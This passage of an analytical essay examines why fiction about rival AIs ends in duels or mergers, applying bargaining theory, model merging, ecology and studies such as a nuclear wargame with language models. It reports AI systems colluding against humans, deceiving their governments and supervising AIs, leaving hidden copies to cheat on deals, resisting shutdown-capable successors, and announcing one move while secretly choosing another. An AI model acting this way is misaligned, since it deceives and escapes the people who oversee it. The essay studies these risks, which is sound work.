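Limited length explains at most some of these endings. Films last about two hours, so their writers may have no time for several AIs with different aims, and none of the three films has a plural ending, compared with four of the seven novels. But short stories, which have the least room, have the highest share, with three out of four. *Person of Interest* ran for more than a hundred episodes and still ended in a duel.

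The last season of *Person of Interest* had 13 episodes, down from the usual 22 or 23, according to TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Talk Creative Freedom in the Final Season*. That may have hurried the final battle, but Nolan and Plageman had said well before then that they knew where the story was going, and the show's extra length gave them a longer middle.

The medium looks more important than the length. Seven of the eleven printed works leave several AIs in place, against one of the six on screen (*Terminator Zero*). One reason may be that Banks can print the messages his ships send each other, but a director has to show something. Nolan compared the fight in the satellite to armies that each send out one champion, except that by this point only the champions remain. He admitted to Fowler and Goldman that it was hard to visualize.

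But this difference nearly disappears if we compare only stories with two rivals. Three of the four in print end in a duel or a fusion, as do four of the five on screen. Among printed stories with three or more AIs, only one of seven does. So screen stories may end this way more often because screenwriters prefer to write about pairs, rather than because they especially like duels and fusions.

### What is left, and how to test it

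The Cold War can't be a general cause because it doesn't fit the dates, and neither can running time, since it doesn't explain the short stories. Tufekci's distinction and the religious images describe how writers tell and decorate these plots better than they explain the endings. The need for closure still holds in a weaker form, which is that a story needs to answer whatever question it has raised.

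The number of AIs at the start predicts the ending best, but sixteen works are too few to show why. Woloch would say that readers can follow only two, and Lévi-Strauss that people think in opposites, so both explanations lead us to expect pairs. Very long works could help distinguish them. If attention is the limit, writers with a hundred episodes should introduce more AIs, whereas a taste for opposites should keep the number at two however long the work is. *Person of Interest* stayed at two, which slightly favours the second explanation, but it is only one series.

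A proper study would need many more stories, as well as an unbiased list. Telling a 60% rate of duels and fusions from a 40% rate takes roughly 95 stories in each group, with the usual allowances for chance. The researchers would have to record how many AIs each story starts with, how many of them have a developed personality, and whether the story's makers expected to continue it. Adaptations like those of *Colossus* and "Autofac" would be especially useful because they change the medium while keeping much of the plot.

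The study would also need a comparison group of stories about human rivals. Stories about two gunfighters or two claimants to a throne often end with one winner too, so the duels may have little to do with AI. Fusion is different, because a writer can end a rivalry by turning both parties into one person only if their minds can be joined. Writers may use fusion partly because it is new.

### Endings that nobody meant as forecasts

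The explanations so far are about what causes these endings. A novelist might reply that the endings have a meaning instead, and Gibson would probably agree. In the extract from his Paris Review interview that Boing Boing (2011) printed, he doubts that fiction should predict the future and calls science fiction's record of doing so "quite shabby". He told McCaffery that the computers in his books are simply a metaphor for human memory. When he wrote *Neuromancer*, he didn't know that computers had disk drives.

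On this reading, the merger of an AI that acts with an AI that preserves the dead is about what a person would be without memory, and is not a prediction about AI. The endings of *Colossus* and "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" also work well as warnings about the people who build such machines, whatever the machines would really do.

The reply applies less well to Nolan. He told io9 that he and Plageman loved "playfully predicting the future", and in 2014 he thought roughly human-like AI might arrive within five to ten years. But he also predicted that there would be many AIs and then wrote a duel, so even a writer who enjoys forecasting doesn't necessarily end a series with his forecast.

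Audiences may still take such an ending as a forecast. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, calls this good-story bias. If films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overrate the ones that make good stories, because they feel familiar, and underrate the dull ones. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. That may be much more likely than heroes beating an army of robots, but it would be less entertaining to watch.

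Saying that writers choose duels and fusions because they make good stories is nearly circular, since the main sign that an ending makes a good story is that writers keep using it. The explanation also can't be checked against published stories, because the dull ones never got written. And stories in which several AIs share a world needn't be dull, as Banks and Wells show.

Bostrom's argument works better as a warning to readers, and it doesn't depend on what the writer intended. He starts from a supposition about where our intuitions come from, and he calls the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. If the supposition is right, someone brought up on *Colossus* and *Person of Interest* should think it more likely than they do that several AIs will go on doing business with each other for decades and nothing much will happen. But the same correction applies to dull disasters, and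 Bostrom thinks it might raise our estimate of the total risk.

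## Would rival AI systems have reason to fight or to merge?

War uses up part of what the two sides are fighting over. If both sides can roughly foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that result beforehand and avoid the losses. The central puzzle about wars between countries is why they happen anyway, and it applies just as well to Samaritan and the Machine.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops two sides from reaching an agreement that would avoid war. He leaves aside irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. His argument may therefore apply better to AI systems than to governments, if the systems calculate carefully and bear their own losses.

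### Why there is usually a deal to be had

Suppose two AI systems want the same prize, such as the use of a large group of data centres, and it is worth 100 to either of them. The stronger system would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. War is worth 50 to the stronger side (60% of 100, minus 10) and 30 to the weaker one (40% of 100, minus 10). Both sides would do better with any settlement that gives the stronger one between 50 and 70, a span called the bargaining range.

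More generally, if the stronger side wins with probability *p*, and war does damage to the two sides equal to fractions *a* and *b* of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. The odds determine where the range lies, and the damage determines how wide it is. So the more damage a war would do, the easier it should be to avoid. If two AI systems could fight entirely in software, with damage of 1 to each, the range would shrink to between 59 and 61.

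The result also depends on neither side liking to gamble. That is plausible for most governments, but an AI might have a project that needs all the data centres. It would then fight for a 60% chance of getting them all rather than accept a 70% share, which would be useless to it.

The range of deals both sides would accept can also disappear if they disagree about the odds. If the stronger side believes it has a 75% chance of winning, it demands at least 65. If the weaker side believes its own chance is 50%, it expects 40 from a war and concedes at most 60. No division satisfies both, because their estimates add up to 125%, and the extra 25 points are more than the 20 they would lose between them by fighting.

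Fearon argues that two sides who disagree about which would win a war may fail to correct the mistake by comparing notes, because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe any boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

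AI systems might do better by inspecting each other's code or by running trial wars in a simulation that both trust. In *Person of Interest*, Finch runs a crude version of such a simulation on two laptops, but Samaritan never agreed to its rules. An AI that reveals its code also shows its rival where to attack, and in a simulation each side would have an incentive to submit a copy that fights better than the original.

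Even with the odds settled, the two would have to choose one point in the range. An equal split would give the stronger side 50. Giving each side the same gain over what it expects from war would give the stronger side 60, and dividing the prize in proportion to those expectations would give it 62.5. Each rule sounds fair, but two systems whose makers had committed them to different rules might never agree. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining could fail even between superintelligent systems that faithfully serve their developers, and that the developers are well placed to address this beforehand.

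### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two systems can agree on the odds and on a fair division and still fight, because neither can trust the other to keep the deal. Fearon illustrates this problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. The prospect of a long future together doesn't help, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead and unable to punish it.

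How much this matters depends on the advantage of striking first. The table uses the same prize and costs as before.

| Situation | Least the stronger side accepts | Most the weaker side concedes | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides put the odds at 60 to 40 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Each side overrates its own chances, at 75% and 50% | 65 | 60 | None |
| Striking first adds 5 points to the attacker's chances | 55 | 65 | 10 |
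| Striking first adds 15 points to the attacker's chances | 65 | 55 | None |

In the last row, both sides know everything and would be better off at peace, but under any agreement at least one of them gains by attacking.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often eliminates the range of settlements both sides would prefer to war. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage usually only narrows the range, which makes other bargaining problems harder to solve. The advantage could be larger in a war between AI systems, since a surprise cyberattack might disable the victim before it can respond, though nobody knows whether defenders would be so helpless.

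A change in relative power causes a similar problem. Suppose the stronger side can see that its chance of winning will drop from 60% to 20% by next year. War today is worth 50 to it. Its rival can promise it 60 for good, but next year the stronger side would settle for anything above 10, and the rival will know that. The rival would willingly hand over more now to avoid war this year, but if most of the prize is future income, it may not have enough to offer.

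Powell (2006), building on Fearon's work, finds large, rapid shifts in power behind all of these commitment problems. He includes disputes over things that affect later bargaining, such as the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. Computer chips may play a similar role for AI, since a system that gives up part of its computing power to keep the peace will be weaker when its rival makes further demands. If AI systems can improve quickly, the shifts could be both large and rapid, which is why I think this is the most worrying of Fearon's mechanisms.

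The last possible cause is a prize that can't be divided. Fearon accepts that such prizes could cause a war in principle but doubts that many exist, because the side that goes without can usually take money or a concession on something else. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. Even though Samaritan and the Machine disagree about how anyone may treat people, they could have divided the country by city or taken turns.

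A lottery only works if the loser accepts the result. If our two AI systems draw lots for the whole prize at odds of 60 to 40, the loser gets nothing by keeping its word, while war is still worth 50 to the stronger side and 30 to the weaker one, so either would fight after losing. Powell argues that the bargaining range still exists when the prize is indivisible, but there is no way to hold the parties to their agreement.

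### A successor that serves both sides

Merging would solve that problem, because afterwards there would be nobody left to break the agreement. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about future AI, Dai (2008) makes the case by comparing AI systems with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they lose money by haggling, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge instead, they save some of those costs, but it becomes harder to get managers and employees to work for the firm rather than for themselves. Dai suggests that AI systems might find merging much more attractive than companies do. By merging he means something like building a third AI that pursues a combination of the two sides' goals.

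Dai returned to the comparison in a later post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). He notes that the cost of coordinating human employees grows faster than the company does, and eventually limits its size. Artificial general intelligence could remove much of that limit, since copies with the same goal don't need managers to keep them honest. A merged AI could then grow very large without internal conflict breaking it up.

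Combining two sets of goals usually starts with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. An agent that follows the standard theory of choice ranks gambles by their average utility. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the members of a group and the group itself all choose this way, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If two AI systems with utility functions *U*₁ and *U*₂ merged, their successor would maximise *w* × *U*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *U*₂, where *w* is the weight on the first system's utility.

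Formulas other than a weighted sum can lead the successor to choose a plan that both of its makers like less than an alternative. Suppose the two systems tell their successor to make the worse-off side as well off as possible in every outcome. It can choose a plan worth 40 to each side, or toss a coin to decide which side gets 100 and which gets nothing. The successor chooses the first plan, because the coin toss always leaves one side with nothing. But before the toss, the coin is worth an average of 50 to each side, so both makers would have preferred it. A weighted sum with equal weights chooses the coin toss.

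The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so the systems have to bargain over them. Suppose they choose 0.6 and 0.4 to reflect their chances in a war, and each unit of the prize is worth the same to either side. The successor scores 0.6 for every unit it spends on the stronger side's goal and 0.4 for every unit it spends on the weaker side's. It therefore gives everything to the stronger side, and the weaker side would have done better by fighting. The weights produce a 60 to 40 division only if utility rises with the logarithm of the amount, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Otherwise the two systems also need to write a division or a lottery into the agreement.

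Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that both sides agree on the probabilities. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, showed in 2017 that if they don't, the best successor, as both sides judge it, changes the weight it gives each side's goals over time, gradually favouring the side whose predictions come true. In effect, each side willingly bets part of its influence on its own beliefs, because it expects to win.

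None of the stories about fusion includes merger terms like these. Colossus and Guardian demand to be linked, and Wintermute feels driven to unite with Neuromancer, but readers never learn how much each machine's wishes count in the merged system.

### What each side would have to check

Before letting itself be replaced, each system would need to know that the successor will pursue the agreed combination of goals. It would also need to know that the other system had described its goals honestly, since a system that exaggerates the strength of its preferences gains influence over the result. And it would have to make sure that its rival hands over all its resources and shuts down, with no copy running elsewhere.

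Optimists expect AI systems to find it easier than people do to prove their intentions to each other, since they can share their source code. But the code of a present-day language model is little help in predicting what it will do, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, set during training. No known method can reliably read a goal from them. A very capable system might also learn to fake whatever evidence would convince its rival.

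AI systems may eventually be able to read each other's goals. A system with its goals in a separate, readable part could merge more easily, and if merging is a big advantage, such systems would tend to displace the others. This assumes that only systems that cooperate get the benefits. If a system can get them without contributing its own resources, systems that cheat have the advantage instead.

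Cheating could also be easier for software than for people. A person who breaks a contract has only one body, which the police can find, but a program may be able to leave a copy of itself on a rented server before the handover begins.

Merging is also a problem for AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Most people would want an AI to allow this, but a rival system has little reason to join a successor that the first system's owners can switch off. If merging does bring large advantages, safe systems could be excluded from them.

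The two sides could skip some of the checking if they proceed in stages. They could build the successor at a site both can watch, then transfer resources to the successor a little at a time. A side that backed out halfway would already have given resources to a system that would now be its rival's ally.

### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a merger in some detail. An American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs ending with Agent-5, and a Chinese company called DeepCent builds DeepCent-2. In one of the scenario's two endings, neither AI has the goals its makers intended. Their goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

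Each AI tells its own government that the other side is building terrible weapons, and so gains factories, robots and a place in the armed forces. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, would replace them both and promote the flourishing of America, China and everyone else. International monitors watch as America replaces the chips that run Agent-5. The treaty is really a compromise between the two AIs, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals. By mid-2030 it no longer needs people and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

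Neither AI has to trust the other. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it controls only the remaining 70% of its own machines and has to fight the other 30% as well as everything on the opposing side. If the two sides started equal, that is 70 against 130. A hidden data centre wouldn't be much use either, since the cheat's own infrastructure would increasingly consist of machines that are bound to hunt for it.

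Gradual replacement is a good answer to the problem of broken promises, except at the start. When the replacement is 1% complete, the odds are still close to those of an ordinary war, so a side with a large first-strike advantage would attack then.

The method also depends on both sides being able to tell what Consensus-1 wants. AI 2027 says that building an AI to carry out a treaty is impossible today, but predicts that it will be easy once somebody has worked out how to control AIs much cleverer than people. In the story, though, cleverer AIs keep fooling less clever ones. Agent-4, for example, deceives Agent-3, which is supposed to supervise it. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, when Agent-5 is already far ahead, yet it helps to design Consensus-1 and, as far as the story tells us, isn't fooled in a similar way. The closing pages describe an Earth that Consensus-1 has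 rebuilt as "Agent-4's version of utopia" and don't mention anything DeepCent-2 wanted. DeepCent-2 may have got its share elsewhere in the solar system, or it may have made a very bad bargain.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later version by the same group, AI Futures Project, has more rivals, with two other American companies only a month behind OpenBrain. Consensus-1 appears again but has a different job. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy, it enforces a treaty that limits Agent-4 to 25% of the resources in space and another AI, Deep-2, to 50%. If the two original AIs go on using their shares, this is lasting plurality rather than fusion, with Consensus-1 as the enforcer missing in Fearon's account. Consensus-1 would also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because nobody could defy it.

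Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project site, objects to treating Consensus-1 as an impartial arbiter that keeps humans in charge, and calls it "the heat-death of Human Agency". The phrase is somewhat overstated, but the worry is reasonable, because an enforcer strong enough to hold two superintelligent AIs to a treaty could also ignore the people who asked for it.

### Averaging two neural networks

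Engineers already merge AI models, though not in the way Colossus merges. A neural network is a long list of numbers. If two networks have the same layout, an engineer can average them number by number, so that 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other become 0.5, and then run the result as a single network. The two models don't negotiate, and both originals still exist as files.

The average of two separately trained networks is usually useless. Two tiny networks might each learn to recognise cats and dogs with two internal units. In one, the first unit responds to cats and the second to dogs, while in the other the reverse is true. Both networks work, but in their average each unit responds equally to cats and dogs. A real network has thousands of units in each layer, and the same skills could be arranged among them in any order.

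The usual solution is to merge only models that began as copies of the same trained network. When engineers train these copies further on different tasks, the units mostly stay in the same positions. A method called task arithmetic subtracts the original network's numbers from each copy's to find what changed, then adds a fraction of all those changes to the original.

A merged model can outperform the models it was made from. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that they had merged a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics, all descended from the same network. One of their merged models solved 52% of a set of maths problems in Japanese, while none of the three original models solved more than 30%. In the same year, the Canadian company Cohere described training specialist versions of its Command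 A model and merging them into one model with 111 billion parameters. Researchers at ByteDance improved large models by averaging snapshots of a single model taken at different points in its training.

Merging is still unreliable, however. In 2025, Oğuz Kağan Hitit and colleagues tested six merging methods on models derived from four open language models. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably improved performance, and most of the others made it considerably worse.

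Researchers can merge some unrelated networks. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed that they could rearrange the units of one image-recognition network to match those of another before averaging the two. This worked for some wide networks but not for every design. Rival companies' models are even harder to merge because they often differ in layout as well as training, which leaves many of the numbers in one model with no counterpart in the other to average with.

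Model merging therefore suits siblings much better than rivals. By this standard Wintermute and Neuromancer, which come from one family firm, are more plausible candidates than Colossus and Guardian. Merging also combines the models' abilities without settling whose goals the combined model will have. Hasan Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that popular merging methods can accidentally pass on one model's unsafe behaviour to the combined model. If two rival companies wanted something like Consensus-1, they would probably have to train a third model from scratch on behaviour that both had approved.

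### Three language models with nuclear weapons

Experiments can at least show how current models behave when someone makes them rivals. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models in charge of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

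On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Then each announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and neither player could see the other's choices until both had moved. They chose from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could last up to 40 turns.

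| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Share of its games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the ladder of actions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting line.

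The models also had good reason to doubt each other's statements. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at the middle levels of escalation it went further than announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint, and its opponents learned to rely on that. In one game against Gemini, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before the deadline. This is close to Fearon's account, in which rivals misjudge each other because their intentions are private and their signals misleading.

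Copies of the same model weren't reliably peaceful either. Two Claudes reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and their game ended on the seventh, while two GPT-5.2s never went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. Common ancestry matters a lot for averaging models' weights, but it didn't stop the two Claudes from fighting once Payne had given them opposing countries.

The games may have had almost no bargaining range, so they don't show that AI systems can't find one. Every game produced a winner, either by knockout or on the final balance. A player who expects to lose at the deadline gives up nothing by gambling, and concessions have little use when players can only win or lose. Fearon's argument applies only when there is a settlement that both sides value and fighting has costs that neither side would recover by winning.

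The instructions also pushed the models towards a fight. Payne told them to play one of the leaders as unpredictable, and at least one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. When a model follows such instructions, its behaviour partly shows that it can play an assigned role.

To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, never a milder one. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident escalated a severe but more limited choice by GPT-5.2. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, criticizes the study's charts for counting such accidents as the models' own actions. Payne explains the two cases several times in the text, but the criticism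 of the charts is fair, and the headlines left the accidents out.

Reports of the study were also imprecise about its main figure. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95% as the rate of nuclear threats. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, say that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. In the original study, at least one side did so in every game, and both sides did in 95%. The rate of tactical nuclear use was also 95%.

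The study covers only 21 games, and GPT-5.2's complete failure without a deadline is based on just four of them. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer reviewed. Deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario.

A simpler experiment would test Fearon's theory better. Researchers could offer two models a prize of 100 to divide and let them exchange offers. If the models fought, their odds of winning would be 60 to 40 and each would lose 10. Each would be rewarded according to what it kept. Researchers could then hide the odds from one model, or give an advantage to whichever attacks first, and see when the models stop reaching agreements.

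## What happens when many AI systems share the same world?

Theories of bargaining usually describe two parties who want the same prize, and the interaction ends when they agree or fight. Two AI systems in the same economy would deal with each other repeatedly over different things, and each could reward or punish the other for its earlier behaviour. They might specialise and so seldom want the same thing. New systems would also keep arriving. The two might depend on the same chip supplier or operate under rules that neither had written. Together, they might do a lot of damage that neither intended.

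Stories that end in a duel or a fusion leave out nearly all of this. Banks used some of it in *Excession*, but the evidence comes from everyday settings, such as petrol stations and the list of languages beside a Wikipedia article.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

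| Failure | What the agents want | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same outcome | They choose actions that don't fit together |
| Conflict | Different outcomes, with some overlap | They miss a result that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none |
| Collusion | Usually different outcomes | They cooperate where people wanted them to compete |

Wanting the same outcome is a strict condition. Two footballers on the same team meet it if they only want the team to win, but not if each wants to score the winning goal. By this standard, the war between Solcom and Divcom is a conflict even though both have the same instructions, because each wants to be in command. *Colossus* is a story about collusion, since its two machines cooperate at their governments' expense.

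Miscoordination is the least dramatic of these failures. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it by training two versions of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, to drive by different conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as in India. Without this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. With it, they failed in 31 of 40, even though each correctly followed the convention it had learned.

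Better AI systems will probably avoid many such failures by talking to each other first, though there won't be time for that when a driver has half a second to react. Conflict and collusion may get worse as systems improve, because both come from the systems' goals.

Conflict in this sense covers much more than war, such as a fishery collapsing because every boat takes slightly too much. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models by putting groups of agents in charge of a shared lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs.

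How agents behave together also seems to depend on who made them. In another 2024 experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a repeated game of give and take over several generations, with each new generation inheriting successful strategies from the last. According to Hammond and colleagues, groups of Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90% of the time throughout. Groups of GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, while Gemini groups often fell below 60%. Those models are long out of date, so we can infer little about their successors from these figures. But the spread suggests that predicting how a population of AI systems will behave requires knowing who built its members.

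### When two competitors can both survive

Ecologists use a standard model to work out whether two species that use the same food can both persist. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed it independently in the 1920s. Each species has a capacity, the population it would reach alone. A competition coefficient gives the share of a place in one species' capacity that each member of the other species takes up.

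Suppose the capacities are 100 and 80. Each member of the second species takes up 0.5 of a place that the first could have used, and each member of the first takes up 0.4 of a place that the second could have used. If the populations are *N*₁ and *N*₂, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which they would grow with plenty of room, then:

growth of the first = *r*₁ × *N*₁ × (1 − (*N*₁ + 0.5 × *N*₂) / 100)

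growth of the second = *r*₂ × *N*₂ × (1 − (*N*₂ + 0.4 × *N*₁) / 80)

Both species stop growing when their places run out, which happens at populations of 75 and 50. The first species then fills 75 of its 100 places and loses the other 25 to its rival. The second fills 50 of its 80 and loses the other 30. The populations always settle at these numbers if both species are present at the start.

If the second coefficient rises from 0.4 to 1.2, the first species takes up 120 of the second's places when it reaches its capacity of 100. The second has only 80 places, so it dies out. The second species can't do the same to the first, because even at its capacity of 80 it takes up only 40 of the first's 100 places.

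| Effect of the second on the first | Effect of the first on the second | Populations in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 75 and 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | About 92 and 15 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 100 and 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 100 and 0, or 0 and 80 |

With the other numbers fixed, the second species survives as long as the coefficient stays below 0.8, the ratio of the two capacities. In the last row, each species suppresses its rival enough to drive it out, so the one that gets established first usually wins. The growth rates don't change the outcome in the other rows. A faster-growing species reaches its final population sooner, but that population is no larger.

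For AI systems, the population might stand for the amount of paid work each one does, and the coefficients for how much they compete for the same customers, chips and electricity. A system that reads X-rays and one that drafts contracts would have low coefficients and could coexist for a long time, even if one were much better at its job. Two general assistants at the same price would be closer to the third row. The weaker one would run out of customers without either attacking the other, which is how most companies lose to competitors. Writers rarely end a rivalry between AIs this way.

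The comparison with AI fails in several places, most seriously because the model treats the coefficients as fixed. Hammond and colleagues point out that natural selection is slow and works with small genetic differences, whereas developers can retrain an AI or rewrite its software almost at will. A system losing at a coefficient of 1.2 could move into another line of work before it disappeared. The leader could also copy its rival's speciality, which would raise the coefficient.

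AI systems also don't breed. People decide how many copies to run, and a government may pay for a national system that no market would support. A company can restart a retired system from a file, which is impossible with an extinct species. Species also can't make threats, sign treaties or merge, so the ecological model leaves out the bargains that Fearon and Dai discuss. It also has exactly two competitors, while the number of AI systems keeps changing.

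### Seventeen leaders in 28 months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Half of them led for about seven weeks or less, and none led for 100 days.

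The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which is right for models but too high for companies, because it includes changes within one company, such as OpenAI's o1 overtaking o1-mini in December 2024. Epoch also counts any improvement, however small, as a change of leader, and some gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. When the count ended, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0.

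Even after these corrections, the race appears to have many competitors and a leader that changes every couple of months, unlike a duel that one side is winning. The competitors are less varied than they seem, however. According to Epoch AI, American companies have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

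With a lag of only a few months, a leader's rivals can soon do what the leader does now. This may not always hold, because the index covers released models, and a company could keep a much stronger one for its own use. Frequent overtaking also puts agreements at risk, since Powell traces broken agreements to large and rapid shifts in power.

Rivals may also be less independent than they seem. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it, so Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a small number of similar models. Two banks might hire competing firms to build their trading agents, and both firms might rent the same model from OpenAI. Both agents might then make the same mistake at the same time, as Bostrom warned about AIs built from one template. In the ecological model, by contrast, a disaster for one species helps its competitor.

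### Did the Wikipedia bots fight?

Simple programs called bots have worked alongside each other on Wikipedia for more than twenty years, correcting spelling, removing vandalism and maintaining links. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined every edit to 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 to find reverts, in which one editor undoes another's work by restoring an earlier version of the page.

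Over those ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. Bots typically left about a month between reverts, so a dispute between two of them could last for years. Most of the disputes came from bots that maintained links between language editions, perhaps because the editions had slightly different naming rules.

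The bots were less quarrelsome than these numbers suggest. As Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge, bots make far more edits than people do, and a smaller share of those edits are reverts. They also believed the disputes had ended by the time they published, because in 2013 Wikipedia began storing the links in a central database, Wikidata.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, went further and argued that most of the reverts were not fights. They read the notes that bots leave with their edits and looked into what each bot was for. They found that the great majority of reverts were routine maintenance and some were collaboration.

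Their best example comes from just after the period of the first study. In March 2013, a program called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in about three weeks. It was clearing away old links that Wikidata had made unnecessary, but anyone who only counted reverts would call this the biggest bot war in Wikipedia's history. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had described the job in advance to the Bot Approvals Group, which discussed and approved it within two days.

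The two studies also disagree about the rules. Tsvetkova and colleagues blame the disputes on the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate. Geiger and Halfaker reply that the approvals group had existed in some form since 2004, that a bot needs permission for each specific task, and that any administrator can block one that misbehaves. Their account is more convincing, because counting reverts doesn't separate disagreements from routine cleanup. Still, approving each task separately might not reveal that two tasks clash, and some bots do seem to have corrected each other's links back and forth for years.

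Most of Wikipedia's bots follow a short list of instructions, so they are barely agents in the sense used here. But they suggest that long-term coexistence among many systems can look like war to an outsider, and that a modest amount of bureaucracy can keep hundreds of programs from interfering with each other.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

In a market, cooperation between rivals can be worse for everyone else than a fight. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. A shop that cuts its price first earns 14 that day, but the other shop responds by cutting its own price, and both earn 6 from then on. The first shop gains 4 once and loses 4 on every later day, so undercutting pays only if it values tomorrow's earnings less than half as much as today's. The shops can therefore keep prices high without speaking to each other,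 provided each expects the other to retaliate.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that very simple programs can learn on their own to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much profit each price is likely to bring, given the most recent prices. Each program usually picked the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random. Two such programs started with no information about the market and competed until their pricing settled into a stable pattern. They ended up with about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over ordinary competition. With three programs, the figure fell to 64%.

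The programs had also learned to retaliate, though nobody had told them to. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

However, the Q-learning programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, too many to be practical for any shop, and a competitor who understood the programs could exploit them.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Many German petrol stations began to use pricing software in 2017. In a 2020 working paper cited by Hammond and colleagues, Stephanie Assad and co-authors found that the software raised profit margins by 9% at stations with a competitor nearby. Where there were exactly two stations, margins rose by 28%. Stations don't announce what software they use, so the researchers inferred which had adopted it from sudden changes in how prices moved. That makes the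 estimates less certain, but if the software only helped stations run more efficiently, it is hard to see why margins would rise most where two stations shared a market.

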